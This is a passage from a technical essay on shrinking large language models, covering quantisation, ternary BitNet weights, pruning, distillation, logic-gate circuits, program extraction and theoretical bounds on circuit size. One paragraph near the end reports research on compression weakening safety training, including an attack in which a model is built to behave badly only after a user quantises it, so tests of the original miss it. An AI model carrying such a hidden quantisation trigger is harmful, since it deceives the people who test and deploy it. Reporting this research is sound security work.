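BitNet, a line of models from Microsoft Research, goes furthest. Each weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying by such a weight means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced this design and reported that a 3-billion-parameter version used 3.55 times less memory than an ordinary 16-bit network of the same size and ran 2.71 times as fast. These gains were far smaller than the tenfold cut in bits per weight, partly because some of the network stays at higher precision.

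*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers, the model takes up 0.4 GB, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a similar model from Alibaba, takes up 2.6 GB at 16 bits. Their average test scores are almost the same, 54.2 for BitNet and 55.2 for Qwen. The gap is wider on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, where BitNet scored 53.2 and Qwen 60.3, although Qwen was trained on more than four times as much text.

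However, Qwen also comes in 4-bit versions, which take up 0.7 GB. On the three tests in Ma and colleagues' comparison, two of these versions averaged 52.2 and 51.2, while BitNet averaged 55.0. So ternary weights need a little over half the memory of a 4-bit model, with somewhat better results.

Microsoft trained BitNet with ternary (1.58-bit) weights from the start, so its results don't show that an existing model can be shrunk that far. Ma and colleagues also tested models that others had converted to ternary weights after training. BitNet, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 60.7 across the tests. A converted Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 49.8, and a converted Falcon3 with 7 billion averaged 50.8 and got nothing right on a trivia test.

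Someone who wanted a ternary version of a leading model would therefore have to train one, which would be expensive. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that rounding only the weights doesn't reduce the cost of training, because the chips still do the multiplications at high precision. They also found that a network trained at lower precision behaves like one with fewer parameters. They estimate that training below 4 bits would require networks more than four times larger for the same quality. BitNet does much better than that, perhaps because it also changes the network's design, but the evidence comes from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

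### Fewer parameters

The simplest form of pruning deletes the smallest weights, which can be a mistake because a small weight may have a large input. Suppose four weights are 0.70, 0.34, 0.24 and −0.05, and their typical inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 20. Deleting −0.05 would change the sum of the weighted inputs by 1.00, more than deleting any other weight. To halve the number of weights, it is better to delete 0.34 and 0.24 and keep −0.05.

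Wanda, a method from Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2023), ranks weights by this product of weight and typical input. They tested it on the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Deleting half the weights, regardless of position, raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26. Keeping two weights out of every four, a regular pattern that Nvidia's chips can use to run faster, raised it to 11.53. This pattern made the large multiplications about 1.6 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 1.24 times as fast, which cut its running time by about a fifth.

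Deleting weights again does less harm to larger networks. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's SparseGPT (2023) removed at least half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters while hardly changing their perplexity. But those models were trained on only a few tokens per parameter, so they probably had more redundant weights than today's models.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers, attention heads or experts, and leaves a smaller, ordinary network that any chip can run at full speed. It does more damage than removing individual weights, so developers usually train the remaining network further. In 2024 Nvidia pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retrained the smaller models by distillation, using up to 40 times fewer tokens than training them from scratch. But retraining can also take many tokens. Meta made Llama 3.2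 1B by pruning and distillation, and Ma and colleagues list it with 9 trillion training tokens, more than twice BitNet's 4 trillion.

Mixture-of-experts models can be shrunk by removing whole experts. Mike Lasby and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras reported in 2025 that they had deleted half the experts from two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, without retraining and with almost no loss of skill at writing code and using software tools. This is one of the most encouraging results for the overhang argument, because it applies to models of the size the argument is about. But they tested the models on the skills for which they had chosen the experts to keep, and experts that are idle while a model writes code may be needed for medicine or Portuguese.

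### A small network that imitates a large one

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the predictions of a larger trained network, the teacher. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign a probability of 90 per cent to Canberra, 8 per cent to Sydney and 2 per cent to Melbourne. Each example carries more information than ordinary training text, which supplies only the word that came next, because the teacher's percentages also show which wrong answers are plausible.

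The student's loss, the error that gradient descent reduces, is

L = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the student gives the three cities 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the loss is 0.60. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's percentages match the teacher's. Developers often mix this loss with the ordinary one. They may also divide both networks' raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight.

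Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They start from a formula for networks trained in the ordinary way,

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As D grows, the term with D vanishes, and the loss approaches a floor that depends on the network's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation doesn't get a student below what ordinary training would reach with enough data and computation. It gets there sooner, provided that the teacher already exists, or has other uses, and that the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with its size. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary training is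 the better use of the money.

Using a better teacher network can produce a worse student, because beyond a certain point the student can't match the teacher's predictions closely enough to benefit from them. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

On these results, a large network helps developers get a good small one sooner, but they could get an equally good one without it. That would make a sudden fall in cost less likely, since small models would improve alongside large ones. But Busbridge and colleagues measured how well networks predict text, and their results may not hold for reasoning skills.

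The best-known evidence on reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the text of about 800,000 worked answers, most of them written by R1, without using R1's output probabilities. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The smaller models scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Another 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, scored only 47.0 per cent.

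The student has 21 times fewer parameters than R1 and scored seven points lower on a hard test, but this is weaker evidence for the overhang argument than it first appears. The student needs 21 times less memory but nearly as much arithmetic, because it uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token, while R1, a mixture of experts, uses 37 billion. The gap in scores was also wider on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the student scored 62.1 and R1 scored 71.5. The student learned a way of working through problems from R1, but its knowledge of language and mathematics came from Alibaba's earlier training on trillions of tokens.

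Developers later improved the method by having the student write its own answers and the teacher score them token by token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 74.4 on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours of this training. The same starting model scored 67.6 when trained with reinforcement learning instead, which took ten times as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek now uses the technique to merge specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields into a single V4 model.

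### Heavily trained networks are harder to round

If a small network can absorb so much from training, rounding its weights might do more harm. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training 465 small language models and quantising them afterwards. The extra loss from rounding followed the formula

δ = C × (D^a/N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b were similar, the damage depends mostly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as bits are removed. A possible explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, leaving less that rounding can safely discard. Beyond a certain point, more training data made the quantised model worse.

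*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same trend in more than 1,500 quantised models and predicted that low-bit quantisation would seriously degrade models trained on 100 trillion tokens. That was a long extrapolation, because the models it tested were trained on at most 300 billion. Kumar and colleagues' largest model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 26 billion tokens.

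Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then examined saved copies from much larger training runs, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In one run, the error from rounding rose early, stayed almost level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply only when the developers reduced the learning rate near the end. In the researchers' own experiments, small models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar rounding errors once the learning rate fell. They concluded that the earlier studies had mistaken an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the data. They also found ways to reduce the error, such as keeping the learning rate higher or averaging the weights of several finished versions.

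Nvidia's work on 4-bit training fits this explanation. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* found that switching from 4 to 16 bits for the last phase of training, while the learning rate falls, closes part of the remaining gap in quality. The final, smallest adjustments seem to be the ones that need higher precision.

But data may matter as well. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error at 4 bits grew with the number of training tokens even in networks trained for 4 bits, though it tested only models of about a billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro doesn't settle the matter, because it was trained on only about 21 tokens per parameter (33 trillion in total), compared with nearly 1,900 for the smallest Llama 3. If Kumar and colleagues are even partly right, rounding does the most damage to small models trained on a lot of data, which are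 also the ones that suit a home computer.

### How much a parameter can hold

A limit on how much each parameter can store would also limit compression. To measure that limit, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace. They then counted the bits needed to specify the facts each network had learned. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or one birth date for every eight parameters.

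That figure applies to facts that appeared 1,000 times in training. The networks stored about 1 bit per parameter when facts appeared 100 times, and worthless text in the training data could reduce the amount much further.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured 3.6 bits per parameter with a different test. They trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much shorter a description of the strings becomes for someone who has the network. This counts everything the network has memorised, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts it can state. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got only 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels instead of random strings, so the number depends a good deal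 on the set-up.

Both of the larger estimates suggest that most of the space in 16-bit weights is unused. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A gigabyte of 4-bit weights therefore held less knowledge than a gigabyte of 8-bit weights, despite having twice as many parameters. These networks were filled to capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ without further training, so ordinary models should lose less. Still, the result shows that quantisation reaches its limit sooner for knowledge than for most other things.

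A trillion-parameter model filled to capacity, at 2 bits per parameter, would hold 250 GB of knowledge, nearly eight times the memory of the best gaming card. But nobody knows how full such models are, or how much of their content is worth keeping. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB, which would easily fit on the card.

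### Damage that average scores hide

A compressed model can keep its average score and still lose something important. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 3 bits kept 93.7 per cent of its score on common-sense questions but only 83.6 per cent on knowledge questions. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model is not a compressed copy of the larger one, but comparing them shows which abilities suffer when a model has about a sixth as many parameters. The smaller model scored 92.1 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 95.8 for the larger one. It was about 5 points behind on general-knowledge questions in Spanish and about 12 points behind in Yoruba, which is much rarer in training text.

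Long reasoning is another weakness of shrunken models, because a model that writes thousands of tokens has more chances to make a mistake. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found almost no loss with 4-bit weights, but at lower precision it found larger losses on difficult problems and in models trained by reinforcement learning.

Shrinking a model can make its answers longer even when they stay correct. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that low-bit models write more tokens on problems the original could already solve. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) attributes the extra length to words such as "Wait" and "But". These words appear where several continuations are almost equally likely, so a small rounding error can change which one the model picks, while the mathematical tokens barely change. Running cost rises with the length of the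 answer, so a model with weights a quarter of the size that writes answers a quarter longer cuts memory traffic by a factor of about 3.2, not four.

*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports an extreme case, a 2-bit version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It solved 20 of 40 hard mathematics problems, while the original solved 27. It used hesitation words twice as often, and 40 per cent of its answers ran into the length limit, up from 25 per cent. It wasn't really small either, because it stored its weights as references to lookup tables and took up 7.23 bits per parameter with the tables included.

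Fewer people have tested whether compression weakens a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Junyuan Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Models compressed to 4 bits behaved much like the originals, but those compressed to 3 bits, or with half their weights pruned, were markedly less trustworthy. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker can build a model that behaves badly only once a user quantises it, so tests of the full-precision original would miss the problem.

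### Why the savings don't multiply

The best results from different shrinking methods may not multiply together. Quantising from 16 bits to 2 saves a factor of 8, deleting half the parameters saves a factor of 2, and R1's 32-billion-parameter student suggests a factor of about 20 for distillation. If these savings did multiply, the total would be a factor of about 320. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which would take up 3,200 GB at 16 bits, would then shrink to about 10 GB and run on an ordinary gaming card.

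One objection is that much of the first factor has already been used up. If nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters take 4.25 bits each, as in gpt-oss, the published model takes up about 850 GB. Going down to 3.25 bits would shrink it by another factor of 1.3. The evidence so far suggests that going down to 2 bits would ruin the model unless somebody retrained it.

The savings from these methods also overlap. The map that scattered pruning needs takes one bit per original weight, however short the weights are. With 16-bit weights, deleting half of them cuts the average storage per original weight from 16 bits to 9. With 4-bit weights it cuts the average from 4 bits to 3, and with 2-bit weights it saves nothing, because the map fills all the space freed by the deleted weights. Structured pruning and distillation need no map, but they produce smaller networks, which lose more accuracy when their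 weights are rounded.

A more realistic estimate would use V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, instead of V4-Pro. DeepSeek trained Flash separately rather than shrinking Pro, but Flash indicates what a network of that size can do. It is weaker than Pro on knowledge and the most complex multi-step tasks, but close to Pro in reasoning when it can write longer answers.

| Step | Size | Multiple of a 32 GB card |
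|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro at 16 bits | 3,200 GB | 100 |
| V4-Pro at 4.25 bits | 850 GB | 27 |
| V4-Flash at 4.25 bits | 151 GB | 4.7 |
| V4-Flash at 3.25 bits | 115 GB | 3.6 |
| The same with half its experts deleted | about 58 GB | 1.8 |

The last two rows are estimates that assume Flash would respond to rounding and pruning as well as other models have. Together the steps shrink V4-Pro about 55-fold from its 16-bit size, or 15-fold from DeepSeek's published size. The result would still be nearly twice as big as the card's memory, and it might be good for little besides writing code. The 115 GB version, which keeps all its experts, would just about fit into 128 GB of ordinary PC memory. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, or about 5 GB, so a PC that reads 102 GB a second could write at most 19 tokens a second.

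## Can a trained network be turned into something simpler than a network?

Quantisation, pruning and distillation all produce another network. The bolder version of step 3 depends instead on conversion, which means rewriting a trained network as logic gates, lookup tables, a formula or an ordinary program. People have made each of these work, but nearly always on tasks far simpler than holding a conversation.

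### Training a circuit of logic gates

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1) and trivial ones such as "always 0". Chips are made of such gates, so a skill expressed as logic gates would need no multiplication.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, found a way to train these circuits by gradient descent. They wire the nodes together at random and keep the wiring fixed, so training only has to choose a gate for each node. To make that choice smooth, they let every signal be a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of a 1. For inputs a and b, AND then becomes ab and OR becomes a + b − ab. Each node also starts as a mixture of all 16 gates. Each gate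 in the mixture has an adjustable score w, and the formula pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ) turns the scores into probabilities. The node outputs the average of the 16 gates' results, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose a node receives 0.8 and 0.6, and only three gates have a noticeable probability.

| Gate | Smooth formula | Result | Probability | Contribution | Slope for its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
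| AND | ab | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.288 | −0.077 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.276 | +0.094 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.044 | −0.017 |

The node outputs 0.608. The last column gives the slope of the output as each score rises, pᵢ × (resultᵢ − 0.608). If a higher output would reduce the network's error, gradient descent raises the score of OR and lowers the other two. After many examples, OR might reach a probability of 98 per cent. The software then discards the other 15 gates and keeps a plain OR gate, which takes 4 bits to store.

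To classify pictures, the circuit has a group of output nodes for each category, and the category with the most 1s wins.

Petersen and colleagues designed these networks from the start to be converted into circuits, rather than finding a circuit inside an ordinary network. Their results therefore bear much more on whether a form that takes little compute to run exists (step 3) than on whether anyone can derive it from a finished network (step 4).

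### The loss from fixing the gates

If the software had fixed the node in the table immediately, it would have kept AND. For inputs of 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.4 but AND outputs 0, and the later nodes were trained to work with 0.4. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the discretisation gap.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues found a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points, because most nodes had settled on one gate by the end of training. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that training on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten categories, can take days or weeks and still leave almost half the network unused. They cut the gap by 98 per cent by adding random noise to the choice of gates during training and using the straight-through estimator. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks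 and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) found that the gap also shrinks as layers get wider.

A circuit can fail even when every node in the trained network puts nearly all its probability on one gate. Gerlach (2026) proves this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, with an example roughly like this one. A thousand nodes each give "always 0" a probability of 99 per cent and "always 1" a probability of 1 per cent, and the output is their sum. During training the sum is 10, the right answer. Keeping the most likely gate at every node makes it 0. Setting any ten nodes to 1 would give a good circuit, but it can't be found by looking at the nodes one at a time.

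In practice the damage is modest. In Gerlach's tests, a small CIFAR-10 network scored 64.6 per cent when the software fixed the gates only at the end of training, and 66.4 per cent when it fixed all of them two-thirds of the way through and then continued training. A more serious limit is what these circuits can learn in the first place.

### Digits and small photographs

On MNIST, Petersen and colleagues trained a circuit of 48,000 gates that scored 97.69 per cent. It took up 23 KB and needed 0.6 microseconds per image on one processor core. An ordinary network with 118,000 parameters scored 97.92 per cent, took up 462 KB and needed 14 microseconds. The circuit was about 20 times smaller and 20 times faster, with almost the same accuracy.

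Part of that speed comes from processing 64 images at once. A processor handles bits in groups of 64, so one instruction can apply the same gate to 64 images, and a core computes about 250 gates per clock cycle. With a single image, the rate falls to about four, unless the circuit uses the same gate in many parts of the image. A home user waiting for the next word of one conversation doesn't have 64 inputs to process together.

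The early circuits were much worse at photographs. The largest, with 5.12 million gates, scored 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 and took 90 hours to train on one GPU. Their random wiring made it hard to use the relationships between neighbouring pixels. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) replaced single gates with small trees of gates and applied the same tree at every position in the picture. In the earlier design, the gradient also shrank to a fifth or less of its size at every gate, so less than one part in 15,000 remained after six layers. The paper therefore started training with most nodes set to pass on one input unchanged.

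The table compares their CIFAR-10 circuits with ones that researchers made by translating networks into gates. TTNet turns each neuron of a specially built network into a lookup table and then into gates. FINN and XNOR-Net are binary networks, whose weights take only two values.

| Circuit | How it was made | Accuracy | Gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTNet, large | Translated | 70.8% | 189 |
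| Convolutional logic, medium | Trained as gates | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| FINN | Translated | 80.1% | 901 |
| Convolutional logic, base | Trained as gates | 80.2% | 16 |
| XNOR-Net | Translated | 86.3% | 1,780 |
| Convolutional logic, largest | Trained as gates | 86.3% | 61 |
| Hirtzlin and colleagues | Translated | 91% | 87,400 |

The translated networks need 29 to 61 times as many gates as networks of trained gates with the same accuracy. Petersen and colleagues explain that even with one-bit numbers, each multiplication and addition takes about eight gates for a weight with only two possible values, while a trained gate has 16 possible values and takes only one.

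This is good evidence that a network can be a wasteful way to carry out a skill. But it is also evidence against converting a finished network, because the efficient circuits came from training on the task again, and the translated ones kept most of the waste. The most accurate circuit in the table is also a translated one. ResNet-20, a small ordinary network from 2015 with only 270,000 parameters, scores about 91 per cent on the same task. No circuit trained as gates has matched that accuracy in these comparisons.

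The most impressive speeds also depend on special hardware. The base version of the convolutional circuit classifies a picture in 24 nanoseconds, 1,900 times faster than FINN. But both run on an FPGA, a chip whose gates users can rewire, and home computers rarely contain one.

### More categories, and language

Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested logic gate networks on tasks with many categories in *From MNIST to ImageNet*. The circuits beat a plain network on artificial data with up to 2,000 categories, each with its own fixed pattern of bits. On ImageNet-32, a set of shrunken photographs in up to 1,000 categories, none of the circuits matched the same plain network beyond 100 categories. Doubling the circuit from 256,000 to 512,000 gates per layer hardly helped.

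They suspect that each output depends on too little of the picture. A gate has two inputs, so after six layers an output depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 9,216 input bits. Adding layers would raise that limit, and 17 are enough in principle to connect one output to 100,000 bits. But *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that extra depth still harmed accuracy in the standard design, even with better starting values. Rüttgers and colleagues describe each gate with four numbers instead of 16, one for each row of its truth table, which keeps accuracy stable and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) tries to make depth useful by giving every gate direct access to the original input.

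In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy levelled off as they made convolutional circuits wider, because the added trees of gates increasingly resembled the old ones. They divided the trees into groups and added a small circuit that picks one group for each picture, much like the router in a mixture of experts. This raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, from 10.55 to 13.35 per cent. They acknowledge that logic gate networks remain less accurate than mature designs and that reaching the scale of large language models "remains challenging".

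The closest thing to a test on language is *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), which trained a circuit to translate English into German. The circuit scored 5.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and 4.39 once the software had fixed the gates. An ordinary network of an older type scored 5.41 in the same set-up. All three scores are far below the 28.4 that the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored on the same benchmark in 2017. At a score of 5, most of the output is useless as translation.

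Other researchers have put logic inside language models without replacing the network. *Predicate Neuron* (2026) added logic layers to a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and reduced its loss on Wikipedia text by 1.3 per cent. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) replaced part of each feed-forward layer, where a transformer does much of its arithmetic, with smooth versions of logical operations. Training became unstable when these operations made up much more than half of a layer.

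No language model of useful quality has yet run as a circuit of trained gates. A network with 10¹¹ parameters, all cut to one bit and multiplied by one-bit inputs, would need about 8 × 10¹¹ gates per token, assuming eight gates per parameter. That is 13,000 times as many as in the largest circuit that Petersen and colleagues trained. A circuit trained directly might need far fewer, but nobody knows yet.

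### Lookup tables

A neuron with four yes-or-no inputs can receive only 16 combinations of inputs. A programmer can calculate the output for each one in advance and store it in a table, so the computer can look up the output instead of multiplying. But the table doubles in size with each extra input. Thirty inputs need more than a billion entries, and a neuron in a large language model has thousands of inputs.

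T-MAC, a program that Microsoft researchers released in 2024, avoids this problem by building the table from the inputs instead of the weights. Suppose four inputs are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and every weight is 0 or 1. The program calculates the 16 possible sums once. It then looks up the sum 1.0 for a neuron with weights 1, 0, 1 and 1, and reuses the same 16 sums for thousands of other neurons. If the weights have several bits, it handles one bit at a time and adds the results.

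This method works on real language models, including versions of Llama with billions of parameters, which are by far the largest systems on any route discussed here. T-MAC generated 30 tokens a second with a 3-billion-parameter BitNet on one core of an Apple desktop processor. However, it only makes the network's arithmetic more efficient. The main obstacle to running these models at home is that the computer has to read every weight for every token, and T-MAC does little about that.

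### Trees and formulas

A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the answer to the last. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Caglar Aytekin showed in 2022 that any such network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. The tree checks whether each neuron's input is above zero, one neuron at a time, and the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. But a network with only 100 of these neurons may need a tree with up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, branches, so the conversion hardly makes it cheaper to run.

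Approximate trees are far smaller. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton (2017) trained a tree with eight levels of questions to imitate a network that classified handwritten digits. The network scored 99.21 per cent and the tree 96.76 per cent, while a tree trained without the network's help reached only 94.45 per cent. The finished network therefore made it easier to find a form that takes less compute to run, which is the kind of help step 4 depends on. Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2018) extracted trees that could play the video game Pong, but they gave the trees the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of the raw picture, so the trees did not have to interpret the picture, which is the part of the task that people usually need a network for.

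Petersen and colleagues describe another method, in which Brudermueller and colleagues (2020) trained a network on medical records, translated it into a collection of decision trees and turned those into AND and NOT gates. Brudermueller's team wanted doctors to be able to check the result, and the data sets were small. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) uses the trained network more directly, as the teacher of a logic network whose wiring can also change during training.

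Some skills that networks learn can be written as short formulas. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operations such as +, × and square roots for a formula that fits a set of numbers, but the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020) therefore first trained a network whose parts each handled a small piece of a physical problem, then searched for a formula for each part. They recovered known force laws from simulated particles and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter. The formulas also predicted unfamiliar cases better than the network did.

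That is the strongest kind of conversion, since the result takes less compute to run and works better. But physicists had good reason to expect short laws in this data, and they chose a network whose parts matched the structure of those laws. Nobody has comparable reasons to expect a short formula that predicts the next word of a newspaper article.

### Programs taken out of networks

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that automatically turns small networks into Python programs. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

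Binary addition shows how MIPS works. The network reads one pair of bits, a and b, at a time, starting from the right. After training, its hidden state always lies near one of two points, which correspond to "carry 0" and "carry 1". MIPS finds these points and labels them with whole numbers. It then records the network's behaviour in a table of eight rows, one for each combination of the two states and four possible pairs of bits. Finally, it searches for formulas that fit the table, and finds that the output bit is a XOR b XOR carry and that the new carry is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. The resulting program adds numbers of any length.

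Michaud and colleagues tried this on 62 small tasks, mostly in arithmetic and logic, and MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. So a trained network can contain a program that a capable programmer doesn't think of. But these networks were tiny, and people already know a short program for every task. The method also depends on hidden states that settle into a few neat positions, and there is no sign that a language model's internal numbers do so in general.

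Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand how a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network had learned to turn the numbers into angles and combine sines and cosines, whereas an ordinary program needs only an addition and a division. The example fits the hardware overhang argument well, since the network does a simple calculation in a very roundabout way. However, explaining even this one calculation took a lot of work.

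As with logic gates, researchers can design the network to be converted. Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so strictly that they could convert it into a Python program after training. Their programs could sort short lists, check brackets and do some simple text classification, but larger programs were harder to train and harder to read.

### Programs written by a language model

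A language model can also write an ordinary program that does the job instead. Nobody has to examine the network's internals, and the program can work differently from the network.

Tzu-Heng Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this for labelling data, such as marking messages as spam. The usual method is to send every message to a language model. Their system, Alchemist, instead had the model write programs that assign the labels, then ran those programs on the whole data set. Labelling cost about 500 times less, and accuracy improved on average. The saving grows with the amount of data, because the model writes the programs once and they can run millions of times.

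In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. This process produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The rule is a short piece of code that assigns jobs without running a language model.

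On the loose reading of "equivalent", these conversions count. A model that needs a rack of accelerators writes a program that runs on a laptop. But each program does one task that somebody specified in advance, usually with a way to test the answer, and the model is still needed for other tasks. A program that replaced the whole model would have to handle requests that nobody foresaw, and no language model has written such a program.

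Hand-written chess engines are the best-known programs of this kind from before language models, and they too cover one task.

### Most functions have no small circuit

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every yes-or-no function of many bits needs a very large circuit to compute it. He did so just by comparing the number of functions with the number of smaller circuits. A function of 30 bits has an answer for each of 2³⁰ possible inputs, so specifying one takes about 1.07 billion bits. Describing a circuit of 20 million gates takes only about 1.05 billion bits, because each gate needs about 52.5 bits, with 4 for its type and a little over 24 for each of its two connections. Circuits of that size can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^(23,000,000) of these functions.

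By the same calculation, almost every function of the 784 black-and-white pixels in a handwritten digit needs more than 10²³⁰ gates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet a circuit of 48,000 gates classifies the digits with 97.69 per cent accuracy. Useful functions have far more structure than almost all others, whose outputs are so random that changing one pixel may turn a 3 into a 7.

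We also know that a learned function has a circuit of manageable size, because the network itself is such a circuit. A network with 10¹¹ parameters would need very roughly 10¹⁴ gates per token, at about 1,000 gates for each 16-bit multiplication and addition. Shannon's argument therefore can't rule out a much smaller circuit, but it also gives no reason to think that 10¹⁴ gates could be reduced to 10¹⁰.

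*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) applies a counting argument to something closer to a real network. A feature is a property that a network detects in its input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Networks can detect many more features than they have neurons because each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. This is called superposition, and it works because only a few features are active at any moment.

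Adler and Shavit prove that computing m′ new features, each the AND of two old ones, takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. The proof covers any system, network or not, whose parameters can be set to compute any choice of pairs. They see this as a limit on how much quantisation, pruning and distillation can shrink a network.

Their own example gives a rough estimate of the limit. Researchers found about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, and thought the full number might be orders of magnitude higher. Twelve million old features form 7.2 × 10¹³ pairs, so naming one pair takes 46 bits.

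| Features | Bits to name each pair | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 46 | 69 MB |
| 1.2 billion | 59 | 8.9 GB |
| 12 billion | 66 | 99 GB |

A gaming card with 32 GB could hold the description in the middle row but not the one in the last. The bound therefore does not rule out an advanced AI at home unless it uses several billion features. These sizes are for arbitrary pairs, and learned features probably follow patterns that allow a shorter description. But real features are also more complicated than an AND of two others, which could increase the sizes.

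Adler and Shavit's other result is less encouraging for step 3. They construct a network that does the job with about m′ (log m′)² parameters of a few bits each. Ignoring constant factors, that is only log m′ times the minimum for any system. For this kind of task, a well-designed network is already close to the smallest possible form, so replacing it with a circuit or program could save little memory. The replacement might still save arithmetic, which the bound doesn't limit.

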